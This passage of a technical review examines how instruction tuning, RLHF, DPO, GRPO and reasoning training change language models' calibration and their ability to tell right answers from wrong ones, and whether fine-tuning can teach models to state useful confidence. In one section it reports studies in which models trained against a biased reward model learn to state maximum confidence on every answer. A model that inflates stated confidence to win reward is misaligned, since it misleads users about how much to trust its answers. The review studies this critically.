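The fine-tuning runs in the last section were small compared with the training that companies give a base model before releasing it as an assistant. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests, first through supervised fine-tuning and often also through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Many recent models then get more reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers have reported both that these stages make the quality of a model's confidence worse and that they improve it. Some of the disagreement arises because some studies measured calibration and others sensitivity, and because they used different readouts.

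### One model before and after instruction tuning

Meta released Llama 3 8B in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Cacioli's four-model study includes both. These are Cacioli's July 2026 results, after the change of measure and scorer, with mean token log-probability as the confidence and a temperature of 1:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, TriviaQA | 47.8% | 58.4% |
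| AUROC2, TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.833 |
| meta-I2r, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.263 |
| meta-I2r, Natural Questions | 0.145 | 0.157 |
| Accuracy gained by abstaining on half of TriviaQA | 26.3 points | 24.4 points |

On TriviaQA, the tuned model's confidence is slightly less informative than the base model's. The 95% intervals for meta-I2r barely overlap (0.282 to 0.322 for the base model and 0.244 to 0.284 for the tuned one), so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference. But on Natural Questions, the tuned model's confidence is slightly more informative.

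Scoring errors alone could produce the 0.014 difference in AUROC2. In a human check covering seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected scorer still marked wrong were right, and this share varied between models by a factor of 2.4. As with the original scorer, such uneven errors can make two equally sensitive models appear to differ, easily by more than 0.014.

The comparison also depends on temperature, and at low temperatures the tuned model's confidence is probably more informative than the base model's. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, the tuned model's meta-I2r varied by 0.016 and never fell below about 0.25. The base model's varied by 0.103, rising with temperature. If the base model's 0.300 is its highest value in that range, its lowest is about 0.20.

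The March version of the study concluded that RLHF may damage metacognitive efficiency in science in particular, and Liu and colleagues repeat this in their survey. The conclusion rested on M-ratio, which Cacioli has since stopped using for open-ended questions. On the new measure, meta-I2r, the tuned model's largest loss is still in science, where it scores 0.140 and the base model scores 0.256. With 634 science questions, the sampling error on each value is probably about 0.06, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although it is the widest among six subjects. In sports the tuned model is well ahead, at 0.350 against 0.269. The finding about science may therefore be right even though the original evidence for it was unsound. It still wouldn't show that RLHF was responsible, because Meta's tuning changed the training data, the style of the answers and the objective together.

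### Calibration after training on preferences

The best-known evidence of harm is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. Base models, by contrast, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

This finding is about calibration, and sensitivity could have stayed the same. If training doubled the log-odds of the chosen answer on every two-option question, a probability of 0.6 would become 0.69, 0.7 would become 0.84 and 0.9 would become 0.99. A well-calibrated model would become overconfident, but the order of its answers by confidence would stay the same, so its AUROC2 wouldn't change.

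Nakkiran and colleagues compared the calibration of three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. They attribute the difference to the training loss, which was proper for the first two models but not for the DPO model. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability matches the true frequency, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. This comparison is more direct evidence about the effect of the objective than the GPT-4 result, but the DPO stage also introduced new data, and the comparison doesn't show how DPO affects AUROC2.

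The chat format may contribute too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* describes work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

In RLHF the model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so it will learn confident wording if the reward model favours it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They took good and bad responses from a standard set, made two copies of each, and added a high confidence rating (7 to 10) to one and a low rating (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating higher, even when the response was bad.

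They then trained Llama 3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In one run, none of the 20,480 training prompts asked for a confidence score. In another run on the same prompts, a quarter of the single-turn ones did, so the biased reward model also scored the stated confidence. These are averages of the results they report on six tests, with the models answering directly:

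| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.551 |
| PPO, no prompts ask for confidence | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.545 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.506 |

Ordinary PPO makes almost no difference to calibration in these averages, although Leng and colleagues write that it makes calibration worse. When the reward model scores the confidence statements, however, AUROC2 falls nearly to chance, and on two of the six tests it is exactly 0.5.

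The reward model gives a similar bonus for high confidence whether an answer is right or wrong, so the language model gets the highest reward by stating a confidence of 10 every time. Once all the confidence scores are 10, any comparison between them is a tie.

The last two rows of the table are unusually good evidence because the starting model, algorithm, reward model and underlying prompts were the same. When the models reasoned before answering, AUROC2 was again lower on five of the six tests. But the effect was weaker for Mistral 7B, and the stated confidence of all these models was nearly useless at the start, so its sensitivity could not fall much.

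### What a reward for being right teaches

As the introduction explained, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else never makes "I don't know" the better choice. But the reward depends only on the answer, so "Canberra, 95% confident" gets the same reward as "Canberra, 40% confident". Training therefore doesn't encourage the model to state its confidence accurately, and any existing tendency to write "95%" can persist.

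Token probabilities do come under pressure. Suppose that on a group of questions that look alike to the model, its first candidate is right 70% of the time and its second candidate 30% of the time. If it gives the first candidate with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

This increases linearly with p, so it is highest when p is 1, whereas cross-entropy loss is lowest when p is 0.7. A reward for right answers is therefore not a proper scoring rule, because the model maximizes it by putting all its probability on its best guess. If training continued to that maximum, questions with 60% and 90% chances of success would both end up with a token probability of 1. Samples would also agree perfectly on both questions, so these readouts would be miscalibrated and would no longer distinguish the two. Training normally stops well before that point, and developers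 often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) reports part of this effect in the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As the model was trained with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for reasoning models, a substantial fraction of its wrong answers became much more probable than they had been in the original model. The usual penalty doesn't solve this, since it also limits justified gains in confidence on right answers. These results don't establish a loss of sensitivity, however, because the probability of right answers may have risen even more.

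### How GRPO can distort a proper score

GRPO has a second route to overconfidence, which can operate even when the reward itself favours honest probabilities. The method generates a group of responses to one prompt and scores each of them. It then calculates

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes responses with a positive advantage more probable.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict events with random outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome (negative cross-entropy), so predicting the true probability earns the highest expected reward. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO nevertheless drove predictions to 99% wherever the true probability was above one half, and to 1% wherever it was below. The calibration error was 0.24, but it fell to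 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

A group of two predictions shows why. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.7, and the predictions are 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the bolder prediction's reward is 0.126 above the group mean. If it doesn't, the reward is 0.549 below the mean. The bolder prediction's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549, or about −0.08, so training discourages it. But in a group of two, the standard deviation equals each reward's distance from the mean, so dividing by it turns the advantages into +1 and −1. The average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training now encourages the bolder prediction because the division has removed the extra penalty for being very wrong.

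Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy hardly differed. The area under the curve also fell, from 0.72 to 0.69, but unlike AUROC2, it measured how well predictions separated events that happened from events that didn't.

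Besides causing overconfidence, the division can flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another when there are several possible outcomes, as proved in *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events.

This mechanism can't explain overconfidence in models trained only on right-or-wrong rewards, because there the division changes how much weight each question gets but never turns a penalty into a reward. The experiment still complicates Cacioli's claim about training objectives. Two runs with the same reward formula and the same data ended with very different confidence because a detail of the optimiser changed what the training actually maximised.

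### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Several studies have found that their stated confidence is better than that of ordinary assistants, even though we might expect it to be poor given the incentives above.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. On six sets of questions, the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. The printed results for two of the reasoning models are identical in every cell, which is probably a mistake. Without those two, the reasoning models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons.

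Calibration and sensitivity improved, and more accurate answers can't explain all of the improvement. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was right less often than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC2 (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues trace the gain to the reasoning text. When they cut the reasoning short at different points and asked for a confidence value, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning got longer, a trend ordinary models did not show. Removing passages in which the model explored alternatives or backtracked made calibration worse, and ordinary models became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of that kind of reasoning. Rewarding right answers may therefore improve stated confidence indirectly, by teaching the model to write out checks of its work that it can then base a percentage on.

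This explanation fits the difference between the confidence models report before reasoning and after it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) asked nine models for their confidence at both points. Accuracy generally rose with confidence both times, but the relationship was usually cleaner after reasoning. Liu and colleagues also report that Barkan and colleagues found reasoning models no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed at a task.

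Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, separated two stages of reasoning training. Their 32-billion-parameter series begins with Qwen2.5, an ordinary assistant. The second model is a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a process known as distillation. The third, Skywork, adds reinforcement learning to the distilled model. All three stated their confidence in words or numbers:

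| Test | Accuracy: ordinary | Distilled | With RL | AUROC2: ordinary | Distilled | With RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 9.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 |
| Logic puzzles | 42.7% | 73.3% | 84.7% | 0.556 | 0.777 | 0.876 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 39.4% | 62.6% | 63.6% | 0.603 | 0.798 | 0.790 |
| Graduate subjects (SuperGPQA) | 31.2% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
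| Current facts (FreshQA) | 35.2% | 36.3% | 36.2% | 0.732 | 0.769 | 0.789 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.615 |

The largest gains in AUROC2 from distillation came on tests where accuracy also rose sharply, so they may partly reflect a change in which mistakes the model makes. On the two factual tests, accuracy barely changed, and AUROC2 rose slightly on one and did not rise on the other. The gain from reinforcement learning is harder to attribute to higher accuracy, because AUROC2 rose on competition math while accuracy fell. However, that test has only 60 questions, each of which every model answered five times.

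AUROC2 also doesn't capture a change in behaviour that users would notice. Across the two factual tests, the ordinary model declined to answer 2,492 times, the distilled model 76 times and Skywork 63 times. Declining is a way of expressing low confidence, and reasoning training nearly eliminated it. Most of the drop came with distillation, where the model was copying examples, although a reward that treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer would also have this effect.

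Sha and colleagues reach a much more negative conclusion in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*. They ran five experiments on 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better, but their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in some series the smallest models' confidence separated them best. Sha and colleagues attribute this to long, deterministic reasoning, which improved performance but made self-evaluation harder. Distilling the reasoning of large models into small ones passed the impairment on to them.

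This conflicts with the results from Yoon and Zeng, whose distilled models mostly had higher AUROC2 than ordinary ones. The tasks may explain the difference. As Liu and colleagues point out, Sha and colleagues used only digit-manipulation tasks. A slip in a long calculation may leave no sign of doubt in the text, whereas a model struggling with an exam question often writes down several competing answers. The other two studies used a wider range of questions, so their results are a better guide to ordinary use, but this doesn't mean that longer reasoning always helps.

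None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the training objective. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models act on their confidence instead of asking them to state it. It found differences between similarly capable models that suggest post-training plays a role. But released models differ in their data and answer format as well as their objective, and a reasoning model does far more computation per question.

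### Seven small models that nearly always state 95% or more

Without long reasoning, small instruction-tuned models often state nearly the same confidence for everything. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven such models 524 trivia questions each. They answered at a temperature of zero, so each model always wrote its most probable next token. One prompt asked for a percentage, and another asked for one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Cacioli registered these predictions in advance:

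| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | On average, over 60% of stated percentages are 95 or higher | Confirmed: 91.7%, with a range of 72.4% to 96.8% |
| H2 | At least four of the seven models fail a validity screen | Confirmed: all seven failed |
| H4 | At least two of the failing models pass when they choose a category | Not confirmed: none passed |
| H5 | Token log-probability explains under 20% of the variance in stated confidence | Confirmed: the average R² was −0.60 for percentages and 0.03 for categories |

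(Cacioli dropped H3 before registration because the base model in the study didn't state any confidence.)

The first result is clear, but the other three should be read with caution. The screen for H2 sorts every confidence value into "50% or more" or "below 50%", and fails any model with over 95% of its values on one side. It would fail model B from the introduction, which stated 95% when it was right and 60% when it was wrong, even though that model's AUROC2 is a perfect 1. The screen therefore tests whether a model uses the lower half of the scale, not whether its confidence is sensitive. The actual AUROC2 values ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which is poor but above chance.

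In the test of H4, five models that had answered most questions correctly when asked for confidence as a percentage fell below 5% accuracy with the category prompt. This may be because the prompt told them to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without asking them to answer anything. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether verbal categories work better than percentages.

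H5 adds little to H1 because the number being predicted hardly varies, which leaves almost nothing for a predictor to explain. The median R² was 0.06, but the average was negative, mostly because one model had an R² of −4.61. A negative R² means that the prediction was worse than always guessing the mean.

Three of the seven models also appear in the July study, where mean token log-probability reached an AUROC2 of 0.833 for Llama 3 8B, 0.792 for Mistral 7B and 0.760 for Gemma 2 9B. With stated percentages, the best of the seven reached 0.683. The two studies differed in number of questions and temperature, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these models had useful information that their stated percentages did not reflect.

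The study can't show that instruction tuning caused the saturation, because the base model gave no percentages to compare. Leng and colleagues provide this kind of before-and-after evidence for one training method.

### How a model produces its stated confidence

When a model states its confidence as a single number, some of the information in its token probabilities is lost. Suppose that on an easy question it gives "95" a probability of 0.90 and "70" a probability of 0.10, and that on a hard question the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. At a temperature of zero it writes "95" both times. The averages of the two distributions are 92.5 and about 84, but a reader can see this difference only with access to the token probabilities.

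Cacioli's paper summarises two studies from 2026 that looked inside the network for the source of stated confidence. In one, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B stores a value at token positions next to its answer and retrieves it when stating its confidence, rather than working out the confidence from scratch when a user asks. The stored value contains information that the token log-probabilities lack, so stated confidence is not merely a worse copy of them.

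Miao and Ungar found a reason that the percentage a model states can still be a poor guide to correctness. They examined the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. A direction in this stream is a particular weighted combination of those numbers. The direction that encodes calibration was orthogonal to the one that encodes stated confidence, meaning that activity can change along one without changing along the other. A probe can read the calibration direction, but the model's stated percentage depends on the confidence direction.

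If that holds generally, training could raise stated confidence without destroying the network's internal information about its likely errors. That would also explain how a probe can do well on a model that writes "95%" for nearly everything. Kumaran and colleagues found graded confidence values in Gemma 3 27B, so saturation isn't inevitable. But a wider spread doesn't necessarily make the values informative, since the same model's stated confidence was little better than chance in Cacioli's atlas.

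## Can a model be trained to state when it is likely to be wrong?

If a network has information about its likely errors that its stated percentages don't reflect, further training might teach it to use that information when stating them. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B in April 2026, in the paper whose introduction makes the claim about training objectives. Before this further training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for almost everything, like the seven small models in the last section. The experiment kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss and changed the text the model learned to write, so it tests the effect of the training targets rather than the loss formula.

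### Making the targets

The model first answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and Cacioli counted the correct answers. The target confidence was 5% for a question with no correct answers, 15% for one, 25% for two, and so on up to 90% for nine and 95% for ten. The training response was the model's most common answer followed by this percentage. If the model had named Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, it would learn to write "Sydney" with a confidence of 5%.

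Cacioli again fine-tuned with LoRA, making three passes through the examples. The test set was 1,000 other trivia questions and 498 questions from MMLU. Cacioli also trained a control model on the same questions and answers, but with the targets shuffled.

### The registered version failed

The plan that Cacioli registered in advance included a filter, meant to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. It kept a question only if the most common of the ten answers was right. This removed 893 questions:

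| Correct samples out of ten | Target confidence | All questions | Questions kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 963 | 963 |
| 1 to 9 | 15% to 90% | 308 | 144 |
| 0 | 5% | 729 | 0 |

Of the 1,107 remaining targets, 87% were exactly 95% and none was 5%. With so little variation to learn from, Gemma stated near-maximum confidence on 98.4% of the test questions, up from 97.7%, and AUROC2 fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered decision rules, this result meant the project should stop.

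The Llama experiment on science questions had a similar weakness because it also trained the model only on questions it had answered correctly. The problem is easier to see here because the targets are explicit percentages.

### The rerun on all 2,000 questions

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on every question, including the 893 whose most common answer was wrong. This run was not in the registered plan, and the paper labels it exploratory. These are the results on the 1,000 trivia questions, with two readouts of the original model for comparison:

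| Readout | AUROC2 |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, original model | 0.554 |
| Stated confidence, trained on filtered questions | 0.509 |
| Stated confidence, trained on all questions | 0.774 |
| Stated confidence, trained on shuffled targets | 0.501 |
| Entropy of the first answer token, original model | 0.701 |
| Best of six probes, original model | 0.837 |

The reported gain is 0.168, with a 95% interval from 0.132 to 0.203, although 0.774 minus 0.554 is 0.220. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but both figures are far above zero.

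After training, the stated percentage was more informative than the original model's token entropy, and it needs only one run and no access to the network. It was less informative than the best probe, which read the middle layer at the last token of the answer. A probe on the first layer at the same token reached only 0.619. The comparison is imperfect because training changed the model's answers, and the entropy and probes were scored on the original ones.

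The shuffled control rules out the possibility that training on any varied percentages would have helped. Both copies of the model saw the same answers and the same collection of percentages, and differed only in which percentage was paired with which question. Both ended with a training loss of about 0.11, so the final loss could not be used to predict that one model's confidence would be useful on new questions and the other's worthless.

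Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training targets, whatever they are. When the targets are shuffled, the best prediction for any new question is a 48% chance of "95%", a 36% chance of "5%" and a small chance of each other value. A model that learns this distribution minimises the loss, but its most probable answer is always "95%". Stated confidence can be informative only if the targets vary with something about the questions that the model can recognise.

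The similar losses are too coarse a measure to support Cacioli's inference that the model memorised both sets of targets equally well. A model that had learned only how common each percentage is would have an average loss of at least 1.0 on each stated value. Averaged over a response of about ten tokens, where the other tokens are easy to predict, this is about 0.10 per token. The shuffled model may therefore have memorised its targets or learned little more than their frequencies.

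### Checking the 0.774 by hand

The trained model used only two confidence values for 992 of the 1,000 questions. It gave 494 answers at 5%, of which 22.3% were right, and 498 answers at 95%, of which 77.1% were right. In counts:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 384 | 114 |
| 5% | 110 | 384 |

There are 494 right answers and 498 wrong ones, which makes 246,012 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 384 × 384 = 147,456 pairs. The two are tied in 384 × 114 + 110 × 384 = 86,016 pairs, which count half. So

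AUROC2 = (147,456 + 43,008) / 246,012 = 0.774,

as reported. With only two confidence values, AUROC2 is the average of two shares: the right answers that got high confidence (78%) and the wrong answers that got low confidence (77%).

The original model gave 572 right answers and 428 wrong ones, and its stated confidence barely distinguished them. A user who accepts only the answers that the trained model gives with 95% confidence gets 384 right and 114 wrong, which is a third fewer right answers and almost three quarters fewer wrong ones.

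The percentages themselves are poorly calibrated. Both labels are off by about 18 points, but relabelling would fix that, as it would for model B in the introduction.

### Why the model used only two values

The 308 questions with between one and nine correct samples were spread over nine target values, an average of 34 questions each, while "95%" had 963 questions and "5%" had 729. At test time the model always wrote its most probable value, which is likely to be one of the two common targets even when a question looks moderately hard.

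Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment. They sampled 50 answers to each of about 37,000 math problems from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The target confidence for each answer was the average of the model's success rate on that problem and the answer's score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0.1. Because the model solved many problems either every time or never, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1.

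When the model was trained on these targets as they stood, three values made up 92% of its stated confidence. With an equal number of training examples for every target value, the top three made up 47%. This balancing reduced calibration error slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14. The wider range of percentages did not separate right from wrong answers any better, though it looks more like real judgement, since AUROC2 was 0.799 with balancing and 0.817 without.

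Gemma's confidence takes only two values, so it can't rank answers that share a value. Cacioli had predicted that sensitivity would also improve among questions of similar difficulty, but it did not improve reliably. Confidence values for the easy questions were too uniform to test. AUROC2 fell by 0.233 among the medium questions and rose by 0.176 among the hard ones (interval −0.214 to 0.374).

### Does training need examples of low confidence?

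Cacioli concludes that "confidence training requires label entropy", meaning that the targets must vary, and that filtering out the low-confidence examples guarantees failure. The first conclusion is right but incomplete, because training on the shuffled targets achieved nothing even though they had exactly as much entropy as the real ones.

The second part is too strong, judging by one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. They trained one version of the model only on right answers, whose targets are all above 0.5 under their formula. AUROC2 on eight sets of math problems still rose from 0.719 to 0.776, with almost no change in accuracy. Those targets were spread fairly evenly between 0.5 and 1 and were lower for problems the model usually failed, whereas Gemma's filtered targets were nearly all the same. Also training the model to give low confidence on wrong answers raised AUROC2 to 0.799.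 Examples of low confidence help, but a good part of the gain came from targets that varied with difficulty.

In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues included wrong answers in training but, for those examples, computed the loss only on the confidence value. The model then learns what confidence to state after a wrong answer, but training doesn't make the answer itself more probable.

### Did training change the answers?

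Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points in the rerun, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The rerun's training set included 893 wrong answers, but accuracy also fell by 7.6 points in the filtered run, which had none. The cause is therefore more likely to be something common to both runs, such as the learning rate or the style of the training responses.

This matters because a model that makes more obvious errors can flag them more easily. A rough calculation limits how much this could explain. Suppose all 75 of the additional errors were among the answers at 5%. If the model had got those 75 right and still given them 5%, AUROC2 would have been about 0.70. That is well above the original 0.554, though no better than token entropy. (The calculation uses the net change, and training may have altered many more answers in both directions.)

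Cacioli argues that the shuffled control helps here, since that model went through the same procedure and its confidence stayed uninformative. But the paper doesn't give the shuffled model's accuracy on trivia, so we can't tell whether its answers got worse by the same amount. As a better test, Cacioli suggests training the model to repeat the original model's answers word for word and add a confidence value. Leaving the answers out of the loss is not a substitute, because accuracy fell from 59.3% to 43.6% when Wang and colleagues trained only on confidence values.

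Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, provide firmer evidence than the Gemma experiment that changing the targets alone can make stated confidence more informative. They took answers that the reasoning model Qwen3-14B had written, along with its reasoning, and replaced the confidence stated in each with the score from a probe. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of these texts with ordinary cross-entropy. On new trivia questions, the resulting model had an AUROC2 of 0.919 and an accuracy of 74.8%. When they left the original percentages in place, AUROC2 was 0.814 and accuracy was 74.7%. Since the accuracies are nearly equal, a change in the number of errors can't explain the difference in AUROC2.

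### What the 0.999 measures

The Gemma targets in Cacioli's paper, like the AUROC2 of 0.999 mentioned in the introduction, come from using the answer key to count correct samples. Yet the paper states that its targets don't come from an external source of correctness, and its title describes the method as distilling self-consistency, a term that usually means agreement among samples.

Agreement among samples differs from the number correct when a model repeats the same mistake. If all ten samples wrongly name Sydney, confidence based on agreement would be 10 out of 10, while confidence based on the number correct would be 0.

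The count of correct samples is almost guaranteed to score near 1, because Gemma was right in all ten samples or in none on 85% of the training questions. If the answer key shows that the model was right ten times out of ten, its eleventh answer is almost certainly right too. The 0.999 therefore shows that the model's answers are stable, and nobody could reach that score on questions whose answers they don't already know.

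Agreement between a model's samples, without an answer key, predicts correctness much less well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared each answer with three further samples on 100 trivia questions. AUROC2 was 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for another. In four of the first model's nine errors, all the samples agreed with the wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.31 between agreement and correctness for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions from GPQA. Both samples are small, but both results are far below 0.999.

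The paper also divides 0.774 by the 0.999 to calculate that the trained model recovers 77.5% of the available discrimination. On that scale, a coin toss would recover 50%. If we measure both values from the chance level of 0.5, the share is 0.274/0.499, or 55%.

None of this means that real self-consistency would make a poor training target. Xi and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on three kinds of target, with three random seeds each. These are the AUROC2 values for stated confidence on new trivia questions:

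| Target | Qwen3-14B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 0.825 | 0.669 |
| Share of samples that are correct | 0.878 | 0.826 |
| Share of samples that agree | 0.876 | 0.809 |
| Probe score | 0.928 | 0.887 |

Agreement worked almost as well as the answer key as a training target. The probe's scores worked better than both, although the share of correct samples more accurately estimated how often the model gets a question right. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model learns the probe's scores more easily because they depend only on what the model's activations already encode. The share of correct samples also reflects differences between questions that the activations don't encode, which the model can only memorise one question at a time. If so, the most accurate targets are not always the best for training.

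### The jump on MMLU

The oddest result in the Gemma experiment is that MMLU accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% after training on 2,000 trivia questions, while AUROC2 rose from 0.535 to 0.616. With shuffled confidence targets, accuracy was 56.1%. Cacioli attributes the improvement to the confidence targets but warns that it needs replication.

The three models wrote their answers in different formats, and a different program extracted the answers from each. The original model wrote answers in the form "Answer: C", and its program extracted an answer from all 498 responses. The trained model wrote a lower-case letter followed by the text of the option, and its program extracted an answer from 470. The shuffled model mostly wrote long explanations, and its program extracted an answer from only 66.

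The reported accuracies match the counts only if the calculation excluded unreadable responses. The trained model's 77.4% is 364 out of 470, and the shuffled model's 56.1% is 37 out of 66. Counting every question would give 73.1% and 7.4%. With only 66 answers, the shuffled model's true accuracy on readable responses could easily be between 44% and 68%, and those responses may not be typical of the rest. The control therefore can't show that accuracy stayed at its original level. The paper also describes checking the program on the original model's format, but not on the formats of the other two.

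Even on the stricter count, the gain is still 19 points. It probably doesn't come from new knowledge, because the same model became less accurate on trivia, which it was trained on. The shorter format may have drawn out answers that the original model could produce but didn't, one of three explanations Cacioli proposes. Training on confidence can also change how a model works through a problem. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to state their confidence after answering began to write longer responses, with phrases such as "let me double-check", when their confidence was low. That probably didn't happen here, since Gemma's responses on MMLU became concise.

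### One model and one seed

The 0.774 comes from a single training run on one small model, in an analysis that Cacioli devised after seeing the first version fail. Its interval reflects the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. A follow-up by the same researcher, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), makes a fluke less likely. It used probe scores as targets and repeated the training with six seeds on each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. AUROC2 averaged 0.836 for Llama, 0.801 for Qwen and 0.771 for Mistral, and varied by only about 0.01 to 0.02 between seeds. Because the targets were different, these runs replicate the general idea but not the training method used on Gemma.

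Cacioli did not calculate meta-d' for Gemma, postponing it to a larger study in which the model would use more than two confidence values. The experiment therefore can't be compared directly with the Llama fine-tuning study, whose null result was in meta-d'. AUROC2 was still the better choice because trivia answers are open-ended, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the model using information it already had about its errors and how much from associations it learned during training between kinds of question and the answer key.

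## Does trained confidence carry over to new questions, and what does it track?

Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence on trivia questions, then tested it mainly on more trivia. A hospital or law firm would need the training to carry over to other subjects. It could carry over if the model learned to report an internal sign of uncertainty that is present whatever the subject, but not if it only learned which kinds of trivia question it tends to get wrong.

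### Targets built from ten answers

Steyvers and colleagues drew ten answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini and taught it to state the accuracy that went with each level of agreement among them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. They then added a random amount between −5 and +5 points to that accuracy, so a question with eight matching answers would get a target between 30% and 40%. The model learned to write its most common answer followed by this target, whether or not the answer was right.

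The researchers also discarded many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, so that high targets wouldn't dominate the training set. This left mostly hard questions. The most common answer was right on 31% of the remaining MMLU-Pro test questions, compared with 54% of the full set.

The random amounts barely affected AUROC2 (0.76 with them and 0.77 without), but they prevented the narrow range of values seen in Gemma. On trivia, the trained model used 81 different confidence values with the random amounts and 12 without.

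### From trivia and math to medicine and law

Steyvers and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-4.1-mini on exam questions, school math problems and trivia. One version learned to state a confidence value for each answer. Another learned to compare two questions and name the one it was more likely to answer correctly, where the target was the question with more agreement among its ten samples. The third learned both tasks. These are the AUROC2 values for the confidence that each version stated about single answers:

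| Test | Before training | Trained on confidence values | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| School math | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The last three subjects were not in the training data. Training on confidence values helped on these too, but the average gain was 0.05, less than a third of the gain on the training subjects. In law, the trained model's confidence was still a poor guide to whether an answer was right. It removed 7% of the uncertainty about this (measured by meta-I2r), up from 1% before training. On trivia, it removed 30%, up from 5%.

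Calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.18 in medicine and from 0.33 to 0.20 in law, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on the misconceptions test. The model got most of its training questions wrong, so it may have learned to state low confidence and kept doing so on this test, where it was right about 80% of the time.

Llama 3.1 70B, the other model in the study, improved more in medicine (from 0.54 to 0.71) but hardly at all on the misconceptions (from 0.66 to 0.67).

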